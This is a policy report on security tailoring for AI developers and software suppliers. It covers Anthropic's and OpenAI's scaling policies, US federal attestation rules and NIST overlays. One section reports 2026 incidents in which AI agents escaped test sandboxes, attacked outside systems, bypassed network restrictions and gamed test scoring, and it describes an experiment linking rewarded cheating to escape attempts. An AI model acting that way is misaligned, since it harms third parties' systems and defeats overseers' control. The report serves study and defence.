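At activation, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the standard's expected range of 5 to 10%. Anthropic also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so it evidently had some, but it did not say how many or for which controls.

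### Leaving out the insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

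Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It means anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Because the standard excludes these insiders, it covers a sales employee who tries to break in, but not a researcher who works with the weights every week and could take them more easily.

Anthropic recorded its reasons in the changelog, which it still reprints in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For ASL-3, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. A second threshold, for models that can do AI research, was mainly about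 models sabotaging the company from inside, which also doesn't require theft.

This argument relies on the small number of potential thieves and overlooks how many people one theft could supply. One employee who put the weights on the internet would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. The company can at least block a jailbreak once it knows about it. The exclusion is safe only if such employees are unlikely to steal the weights, as well as few.

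Critics also asked who counts as an insider. Anthropic's models run on other companies' cloud platforms, where some staff may be able to reach the machines that process weights. If those staff are insiders, the excluded group could extend well beyond Anthropic's employees. If they aren't, they might count as a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic says it can withstand, but the critics doubted that it could withstand its own cloud provider. Defenders of the standard replied that almost nobody at a cloud provider has authorised access to weights, and that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident. The second reply has some merit, because scope determines which attacks Anthropic claims it can stop, and two-party control makes theft harder for excluded employees too. But the first reply covers only authorised access, and the critics were worried about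 people who could reach the machines without it.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the exclusions but gave a different reason for them. The changelog had said that protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states was unnecessary, whereas the risk report said it would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Both can be true, but they leave different amounts of residual risk. Little risk remains if the protection is unnecessary, but if Anthropic can't yet provide it, the risk may be large and someone has to accept it.

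The changelog entry is a better record of an omission than most companies provide, because it identifies the excluded group and gives a reason that outsiders can dispute. Unlike Alder Valley's form, it has no compensating measure, expiry date or trigger for review. A trigger would have been useful because the reason depends on what models could do in 2025.

### Version 3.0 and the risk reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in practice, this meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that general promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its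 recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead in developing a model that can automate AI research.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had been hard to apply, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't show whether it would help a real attacker. A single company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security, and RAND, an American research organisation, had judged its own top security level, SL5, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would determine the pace of development.

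The last argument may justify continuing to build models, but it is a poor reason to lower a security requirement, because a competitor's weak protection does not make Anthropic's weights any harder to steal. Anthropic partly addresses this in the new policy by still committing to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic no longer lists controls in advance for future models, an approach it found "overly rigid". It says a developer should instead make a strong argument that the remaining risk is low, and state which attackers the argument covers. This suits a field that changes quickly, but an argument is harder to check than a list of controls. An auditor can confirm that two people approved each access to the weights, but must use judgement to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would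 prefer third parties to decide.

The new format lets readers see the gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, the second highest of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. The two resemble the current and target states in a Cybersecurity Framework profile, except that the target has no date. Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap has dated goals but is not binding. Its security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, so Anthropic could meet it without making all of them.

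Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models, its safeguards and the risk that remains. The policy has rules for these reports that would also work for an organisational profile:

- If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep it in place or report the change.
- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and send it to the board.
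- Anthropic discloses every redaction, usually with a brief reason.
- At least 200 employees see the full text, so some of them might notice a misleading redaction.
- Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

Such a rule can expose failures, as the August 2026 report did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. This was a failure of the deployment standard rather than of weight security, but it matters for tailoring in general. Anthropic had documented and publicly defended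 its decision on insiders, while its filters were missing from one route. An organisation that records its decisions in a profile still has to check that the measures are running everywhere they should.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes Anthropic's admission that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. That is a serious problem for a scheme that ties security to measured ability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, another critic, thezvi, still takes such documents seriously but no longer literally.

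### OpenAI's framework and the conditions on Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

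The second threshold applies earlier in development than a release check does. An SSDF user can postpone some tasks until shortly before release, but a model at the Critical level could be dangerous while it is still on the developer's own computers.

Cybersecurity is also where the two companies differ most. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no separate cybersecurity threshold, but the company still held back Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, from general release. It later released the same weights as Fable 5 with broader filters, and kept Mythos 5 for invited users. These restrictions were much like those a cybersecurity threshold would have required, but Anthropic used its own judgement in this particular case, and outsiders have no published threshold against which to check its next decision.

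OpenAI applied such a threshold in August 2026, when it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reports. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) adds that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

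Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security for Opus 4 and Astra respectively before they were certain that the models had reached the relevant capability thresholds. This seems right, because waiting for conclusive proof would leave a dangerous model weakly protected during testing. The drawback is that a company may slow its own research for a model that turns out to be less capable than it feared.

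### Models that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, both companies' models entered computers or acted on the live internet without permission, in every case during tests of their hacking skills. For such tests, developers often switch off the filters that make a model refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In tailoring terms, the developer omits a safeguard and compensates with an isolated test environment, or sandbox.

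| Case | Connection to the internet | Where protection fell short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Meant to be closed | The sandbox did not hold |
| Three incidents with Claude models, which Anthropic reported on 30 July | Open by mistake | A contractor's environment had the wrong settings, with too little behind them |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August | Open on purpose | The model took unauthorised actions |

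In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked into the first case. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents on its operational security and two faults in its models. The models reasoned in a way that suited their task, perhaps explaining away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow assignment. The test designers made this worse by telling the models they had no internet access when they did. These conclusions are preliminary, and Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

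### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It then made changes in three areas.

**Environments.** Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and had its models look for weaknesses in the sandbox under supervision. Outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to running sandboxes without internet access by default and checking the settings before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a way around it outside the test. Their prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false.

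**Monitoring.** Anthropic built a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. When it went back through recent internal tests, it found no escapes from its own sandbox but did find incorrect settings that models had made use of.

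Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A model practises in these environments during training, and a badly made one can reward cheating. The company had already frozen all changes to them for about a month in April, flagged over 10% of them for problems, and reinstated those only after repairs. But its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use.

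To test the effect of faulty exercises, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but doesn't prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents. Anthropic presents it only as a partial explanation for them.

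OpenAI's main public steps were the pauses in August, but the problem continued. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot despite network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

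### Comparison with three SSDF tasks

PO.5.1, the task on separate and protected environments, fits the first two cases in the table, but NIST lists separating the environments from each other only as a consideration. It should be more than a consideration when a model is tested without filters, because separation may be the only thing that stops the model from reaching other people's computers. PO.5.1 helps less in the third case, where the testers deliberately opened the connection.

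It also matters who runs the environment. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents because they took place on a third party's systems. But it had chosen to give that party models with reduced safeguards, and it acknowledges that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The SSDF has a similar gap, because PO.1.3 covers requirements for suppliers of software components, while an outside tester receives the model and supplies no component. A developer that shares unreleased models should add a requirement for testers to its profile.

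PO.5.3, continuous monitoring, is the closest match to Anthropic's new classifier. NIST asks only for an alert, which may come too late for a model that takes many actions a minute, so Anthropic's classifier goes further by blocking the action and ending the task. A developer could add this requirement to its profile for tests without filters and require only alerts elsewhere.

Under RV.3.4, a team reviews its development process after a vulnerability and changes it to prevent the same cause from recurring. Anthropic's rules for outside testers and its tighter criteria for dismissing warnings are the kind of changes this task should produce. But the task applies only after someone has found a flaw. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in early April, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it still overlooked outside tests until another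 company's incident prompted it to check them.

### What the incidents leave open

Neither company seems to have published a task-by-task SSDF profile for its models, and the incidents are not enough to establish what an internal one contains. Three different failures could have led to the same result. Anthropic may have kept PO.5.1 but applied it only to its own computers, which would call for a wider scope. It may have included outside testers but failed to check their settings, which would call for better checks. Or it may never have considered whether the task applied, which would suggest that it should go through the whole list of tasks again.

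The incidents also don't show whether the decision to exclude insiders was right. The models reached other organisations' systems, and nobody is known to have stolen weights. An employee with access could have stolen weights before or after July, and these accounts would be the same.

Even the frequency of such incidents is uncertain. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office refers to the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed. If each of the three incidents came from a single run, the rate is about one in 47,000, which is still too many for a company that runs tests on this scale. But the office complains that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and kinds of test the review covered, whether these three incidents were the only ones, or whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. A dated profile could help answer the last question, because an entry for PO.5.1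 written before July would show whether Anthropic had known about the risk from outside testers and accepted it.

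## US federal purchasing: a required attestation replaced by agency judgement

Companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic decide how much to disclose about their development practices, but a large enough customer can demand more. From 2022 the US government required its agencies to have most of their software suppliers attest, in a signed statement, that they followed a common set of practices from the SSDF. In January 2026 the government dropped this requirement and left each agency to decide what evidence it needs.

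### The common minimum

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, after attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates that many agencies installed. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to make agencies follow NIST's guidance on secure development. OMB did this on 14 September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, which allowed agencies to use a company's software only if the company attested that it followed the practices the government had specified.

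The memorandum bound agencies, not companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that neither the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, nor any other rule formally required vendors to provide an attestation. A company could refuse to sign, but it risked losing the agency as a customer.

Nine months later, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (M-23-16, 2023) narrowed the requirement. Agencies needed an attestation only from the producer of the finished product, not from the makers of its components. They also didn't need one for software that was free and publicly available, such as web browsers, because users cannot negotiate with the producer. They still needed one for free trials of paid products.

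M-23-16 also postponed the deadline for critical software to three months after OMB cleared a common form, and the deadline for all other software to six months after. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the form and released it on 11 March 2024 (CISA, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, 2024). The deadlines therefore fell in about June and September 2024, more than three years after Biden's order.

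CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contains four main statements and maps each of them to SSDF tasks.

| What the producer attests to | Wording that leaves room for judgement | SSDF tasks in the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Secure development environments, with separation, logging, multi-factor authentication, encryption and monitoring | Encryption "to the extent practicable and based on risk" | 4 |
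| Trusted source code supply chains, using automated tools or similar processes | "Good-faith effort" | 13 |
| Provenance records for its own code and for third-party components | "To the greatest extent feasible" | 10 |
| Checks for vulnerabilities before each release, a process for fixing them, and a programme for receiving reports from outsiders | "In a timely fashion" | 19 |

The mapping includes 31 of the 42 tasks in SSDF version 1.1, some of them in more than one row, but a producer promised less than that. For example, PW.5.1, the task on secure coding, appears beside the fourth statement, which is only about finding and handling vulnerabilities.

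The 11 missing tasks include all three on roles, training and management support (PO.2), all three on secure design (PW.1), and three of the four on learning from past vulnerabilities (RV.3). The omission of PW.1 matters most for tailoring, because it covers risk analysis and the justification of waived requirements. A company could truthfully sign the federal form without doing either.

CISA based its four statements on subsections of Executive Order 14028 rather than on a ranking of risks, so its choice of these tasks largely reflects what the order's drafters considered important in 2021.

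### Who signed, and what happened if a company couldn't

The chief executive, or an employee they delegated who had authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. The signatory attested that, to the best of their knowledge, the company "presently makes consistent use" of the practices. A deliberately false statement could be a crime. The attestation could cover one product, several products or the whole company, and it applied to later versions until the company told the agency that its practices had changed.

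If a company submitted an assessment by an approved outside assessor, nobody at the company had to sign the attestation. M-22-18 allowed agencies to require such an assessment for critical products.

CISA relaxed its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* before releasing the final version. The November 2023 draft allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, and its statement on provenance was not limited to what was feasible. The final version also specifies that the attestation covers code that the producer itself developed.

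If a company couldn't attest to a practice, an agency could still use its software by the following route:

1. The company identified the practices to which it could not attest.
2. It documented the measures it already had in place to reduce the resulting risks.
3. It submitted a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for closing the gap.
4. The agency reviewed these documents. If it found them unsatisfactory, it had to stop using the software.
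5. From June 2023, an agency that accepted the documents also had to ask OMB for an extension and enclose the plan. Without this request the plan didn't count, and the agency had to stop using the software.

Like Microsoft's exception procedure, this route was for companies that intended to comply later. The form had no box for a practice that didn't apply or for a permanent substitute. An agency could ask OMB to waive a requirement, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time.

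In practice, companies probably often relied on the form's flexible wording instead of seeking an exception. A company that had provenance records for only half of its components could decide that records for the rest were not feasible, and sign the form. The agency would receive the same signature as from a company with complete records. A company that disclosed a gap had to write more, wait for two decisions and accept a deadline. The rules therefore gave companies a reason to tailor the requirements without telling the agency, although an agency would have learned far more from documents about the gaps than from a signature.

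### Two executive orders in 2025

Four days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), to make attestations easier to check. According to the order, some providers commit to security practices but leave well-known vulnerabilities unfixed.

Under the order, officials were to prepare contract language requiring software companies to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting artifacts and a list of the civilian agencies they supplied. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and test a sample against the artifacts. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming each company, and could refer failed attestations to the Attorney General. Once NIST had updated the SSDF, OMB was to add selected new practices to the federal requirements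 and CISA was to revise its attestation form.

President Trump removed most of this, including the provisions on contract language, artifacts and checks, on 6 June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). He kept NIST's update of the SSDF, which led to the draft of version 1.2, but dropped the steps that would have turned new practices into purchasing requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) interprets the order as an attempt to pass federal cybersecurity responsibilities to industry or remove them.

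Trump did not revoke Executive Order 14028 or the two OMB memoranda, so agencies still had to collect attestations. But the White House criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" in a fact sheet on the June order, as GovCIO Media's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order* reports. OMB used the same phrase seven months later when it ended the requirement.

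### What M-26-05 changed

OMB's new policy, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05), dates from 23 January 2026. It cancels both earlier memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16, and makes each agency head responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network.

| Matter | M-22-18 and M-23-16 | M-26-05 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a producer | Attestation, outside assessment, or a plan with an extension from OMB | Whatever the agency decides it needs |
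| Status of the SSDF | Source of the required minimum | Optional reference |
| The common form | Standard way to attest | Optional |
| List of components (software bill of materials) | Agency may require it | Agency may require it in a contract |
| Inventory | Software subject to the memoranda | All software and hardware |
| Hardware | Covered only through the software in it | Agency must have an assurance policy |
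| Decision about a gap | Agency and OMB | Agency |

M-26-05 still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory and to develop assurance policies and processes that match their own risks and missions. It also says each agency should check providers' security using secure development principles and a comprehensive risk assessment. It sets no deadline or minimum content for the policies, and agencies don't have to report the results to OMB.

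Under M-26-05, an agency that wants a software bill of materials from a cloud provider should ask for one that covers the running system, because a list based on a test version could miss components.

Lawyers at Covington wrote in early 2026 on their blog, Inside Government Contracts, that it was uncertain whether and how quickly agencies would develop their own processes. They advised companies not to treat the memorandum as permission to relax, partly because software takes a long time to develop and an agency may ask for evidence later.

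Any agency can still use the common form for now. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has its own version, the *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024). That version's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act runs until 31 March 2027. Unless OMB renews the clearance, companies will not have to complete the form after that date.

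### The dispute over cost and benefit

OMB says it made the change because the old process was unproven and burdensome, put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing tailored requirements, and did not account for threats from insecure hardware.

The objection about hardware is fair, since M-22-18 was about software. The objection about tailoring is weaker, because the old rules set minimum requirements that agencies could add to. Agencies could demand an outside assessment, a software bill of materials or other artifacts, and could attach extra requirements to the form if they obtained clearance. OMB may mean that collecting thousands of forms left agencies too little time for this, which is plausible, but M-26-05 includes no figures on staff time or on what agencies would otherwise have done.

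SAFECode, an industry body for software security, replied that the attestation had not been especially burdensome. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF's requirements already and produce evidence of this in its normal work. It only had to state that it followed the practices, not describe them in a document. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only part of the SSDF, which was the opposite of OMB's complaint.

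This argument works best for established companies. A small supplier without a mature programme might have had to buy new tools, change its build process and train its staff before it could honestly sign the attestation. That would have been expensive, but much of the money would have gone into security rather than paperwork. OMB doesn't separate these two costs when it complains about burden.

The official estimate covers only the paperwork. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) calculates the cost for companies that supply the Department of Homeland Security:

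| | First submission | Resubmission after a major change |
|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 2,689 | 1,345 |
| Analyst's time, at $67.90 an hour | 3 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Security chief's time, at $177.66 an hour | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost per form | about $263 | about $161 |

The estimated total cost is $923,623 a year. The costs per form, based on the department's hourly rates, are tiny compared with the price of most software contracts. But the department took its three-hour estimate from a different form, about telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. It also assumed that any artifacts an agency requested would already exist. In comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an industry coalition objected that the estimate understated the effect on producers. A careful signatory would probably need much longer than three hours to check the practices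 of a large company.

SAFECode expects the new policy to cost more if agencies write their own requirements. Under the old rules, a company could prepare one attestation and use it across the government. Even at the official estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes per form, a company that sells to 12 agencies with different forms would now need 40 hours. Conflicting requirements would take far more work, for example if two agencies wanted different assessors to examine the same build system. SAFECode also points out that agencies would have to use scarce expertise to write their own requirements. It urges them to base any request on the SSDF, and cites a Defense Department guidebook as a good example.

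Neither argument shows whether the attestations made software safer. Executive Order 14144 complained of unfixed vulnerabilities, which lends some support to the word "unproven", but Biden's solution was to verify the attestations, and the government never got far enough to find out whether that would work. M-23-16 had required OMB to start counting the products that fell short of the minimum. OMB cites no such counts in M-26-05, and they would have measured compliance rather than security.

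A fair test would compare vulnerabilities or break-ins before and after companies changed their practices. Letting each agency set its own requirements could in principle help, because agencies with different requirements could compare their results. But agencies do not have to report anything to OMB, so this comparison will happen only if they organise it themselves.

### What the attestation covered for AI models

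OMB and CISA did not mention AI models in the two old memoranda or the form. M-22-18 defined software broadly, to include applications, cloud-based services and products containing software. On a reasonable reading, the rules would have applied to models as follows.

| How the agency gets the model | Attestation needed? |
|---|---|
| It pays for access to a closed model through a cloud service | Yes, from the company that provides the service |
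| It tries out a paid model free of charge | Yes |
| It downloads an open-weight model free of charge | No |
| It buys a product with another company's model inside | Only from the company that sells the product |
| It trains a model itself | No |

The policy in the fourth row left a large gap. If Alder Valley had sold its discharge software to a federal hospital, it would have attested to its own code and to taking reasonable care with components. The base model's producer would have attested to nothing, although the software depends on that model. M-23-16 justifies this on the grounds that the producer of the finished product is best placed to ensure its security. That makes sense for a code library, which the product's producer can scan and sometimes repair, but less sense for a base model like the one Alder Valley uses.

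Even where an attestation was required, it covered few of the risks specific to AI. A company such as Corvane would have attested that its environments were secure, and might have treated its weights as "sensitive data" that needed encryption. But the form covers code, third-party components and vulnerabilities. It has no statement about checking training data for poisoning, so Corvane could have signed truthfully without examining its data.

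This is partly because CISA released the form more than four months before NIST published the final AI profile, SP 800-218A, and did not revise the form afterwards. M-22-18 required agencies to follow later updates of NIST's guidance, but the AI profile is a companion to the SSDF, not an update. The form revision under Executive Order 14144 might have given CISA a chance to add AI practices, but Executive Order 14306 removed that step.

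M-26-05 doesn't mention AI either. It refers agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices", which may or may not include the AI profile. But an agency can now ask for exactly the tasks that suit a purchase. If it wants a model to answer questions from the public, it could ask how the producer carries out the three data integrity tasks under PW.3. If it plans to have a model fine-tuned on its own records, it could add PS.1.3, on protecting the weights, which may contain parts of those records. This would be better tailored than anything on the old form, but someone at the agency would need to know the profile and have time to judge the answers.

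### Purchasing rules written for AI

The most important new rule is a GSA contract clause, which went through three versions in 2026. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and deals mainly with government data. Contractors must protect these data, restrict human access to them, keep them separate from other customers' data, and not use them to train models for anyone else. For system documentation, the draft refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to AI risks. It does not refer to the SSDF or SP 800-218A.

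GSA revised the draft in June and issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause is narrower, applying only if a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data go into or come out of the model.

The final clause goes somewhat further into the supply chain than the old attestation did. Contractors must vet subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. To do so, contractors may rely on attestations and existing audit or certification material, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A signed statement can therefore still be useful evidence, but it now passes between companies, and the common form doesn't fix its content.

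The clause also treats open models more precisely than the old rules, which exempted free software regardless of how much the producer had disclosed. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause distinguishes models whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public from those with only public weights. Contractors must pass the requirements on foreign control down to open-weight models but not to fully open ones.

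MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists further duties, including reporting security incidents within 72 hours and giving the government a way to oversee the system and intervene in it. These duties protect an agency while it uses a model, but the agency can't use them to determine whether an intruder could have altered the weights before the contract began.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has its own five clauses for AI purchases. They cover data rights and privacy, disclosure of AI use and training data sources, dependence on a single vendor, continuous testing, and high-impact uses. Secure development is not one of the five subjects, though a clause on another subject could still include some secure development requirements.

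No known federal purchasing rule calls for SP 800-218A, although an agency may have asked for it in an individual contract. GSA and HUD have used their discretion mainly to specify how suppliers handle data and disclose information about their models. A company that sells the same model under both sets of clauses must track two lists of duties, but may never have to explain how it protected the model during training.

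## NIST control overlays and the Pentagon's tailoring guide

Federal agencies no longer have to collect a common attestation from their software suppliers, but they still have to secure their own systems. They do this using SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each control has a short code, a requirement and a discussion that explains it. Many requirements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to carry out a check. A control may also have enhancements that strengthen it, each identified by a second number added to its code in brackets. Both NIST and the Department of Defense have started to adapt this catalogue to AI.

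NIST uses overlays to tailor the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the writer of an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance for a particular use, and set any values the controls leave open. While the SSDF and its profiles deal with how a producer makes software, SP 800-53 and its overlays cover how an organisation protects a system, whoever made it. An overlay can therefore cover a model in daily use, which the AI profile (SP 800-218A) mostly leaves out.

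The two overlap in areas such as access to models. Under PS.1.1 in the AI profile, each person and program should have only the access their work requires, which matches control AC-06, least privilege. In a draft outline of its first overlay, NIST (2026) suggests separate identities for training pipelines, the services that run a model and the programs that monitor it. Each service account could then reach only specific datasets, model files and computers. An auditor can check this by listing the accounts.

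### NIST's overlay project

NIST started the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not alter its earlier documents, so a search for all the project's documents needs to include both names.

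The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The developer overlay is the closest to the SSDF. NIST plans to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and in draft AI 800-1, its guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. A company that already applies SP 800-53 could use the mapping to see which of the AI profile's 48 tasks it has covered. NIST says this work depends on resources.

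In January 2026, NIST was planning five reports. IR 8605 would contain an overview and the method, and IR 8605A to 8605D would contain the overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, developers and both kinds of agent, in that order. That month, NIST published an annotated outline of the first overlay for a workshop, but it is not yet a full draft.

The project is behind schedule. NIST aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. Its project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still listed nothing newer than the outline, so developers don't yet have a draft of the overlay written for them. NIST intended to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources.

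### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on AI and looks for SP 800-53 controls that would counter each attack. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have and tailors the selected controls to the use case.

NIST assumes that a security failure in the AI system would do moderate harm and that the organisation has already put the matching SP 800-53B baseline in place. It also assumes that the organisation has a security programme with policies and a way of managing risk. These assumptions keep the overlay short, but a start-up that has never used SP 800-53 would have to put all of this in place first. NIST asked for alternatives to the baseline assumption and said it would revisit that assumption.

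The outline has two use cases for predictive AI. In one, a company uses sensor data to predict when a machine will fail. In the other, an employer uses a model to read applicants' CVs, predict who will succeed and do the first round of screening. Both cover models on the organisation's own computers and models that another company hosts.

NIST worked out 11 controls and enhancements as examples and named 48 more that it might include. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, so for those the overlay only adds advice on applying them to AI. The other six go beyond the baseline.

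### One control in the outline

RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, is the only one of the 11 controls in which NIST proposes to fill in a blank. The catalogue leaves the organisation to decide how often to scan its systems or to set a process for scanning at random. The outline tailors the control as follows.

| Field | Entry for RA-05 |
|---|---|
| Already in the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Continuous |
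| Assumption | The organisation can build on its existing scanning process and tools |
| When to scan | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to risk |
| Discussion | Adapt scanning to machine learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries, changing computing resources and model files |
| Related attacks | Two entries in NIST's taxonomy |

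Suppose the employer in the second use case retrains its model every Friday on that week's interview results. If it treats each retraining as a significant change, an auditor can compare the scan dates with the list of model versions to find any version the employer didn't scan. This is easier to check than the AI profile's general advice to retest models after retraining.

But NIST still leaves the employer to decide which changes are significant and how long the other intervals are. If the employer decides that weekly retraining is routine and sets the interval at a year, one scan a year satisfies the control. In its discussion of CM-04, the control on analysing the effects of changes, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The employer therefore can't judge significance by the size of a change, and would do better to define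 in advance which kinds of change trigger a scan, such as a new library or data source.

A clean vulnerability scan is also limited evidence, because scanners mainly look for known software flaws. They may find an outdated library but are unlikely to detect that someone has trained a model to favour applicants from one school.

### Why developers need their own overlay

A developer shouldn't copy the predictive overlay's treatment of SC-07(10), the control enhancement on preventing data from leaving a system. NIST applies the enhancement to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because it assumes that a leak may do less harm during development and training and that ordinary IT measures may be able to prevent one at those stages.

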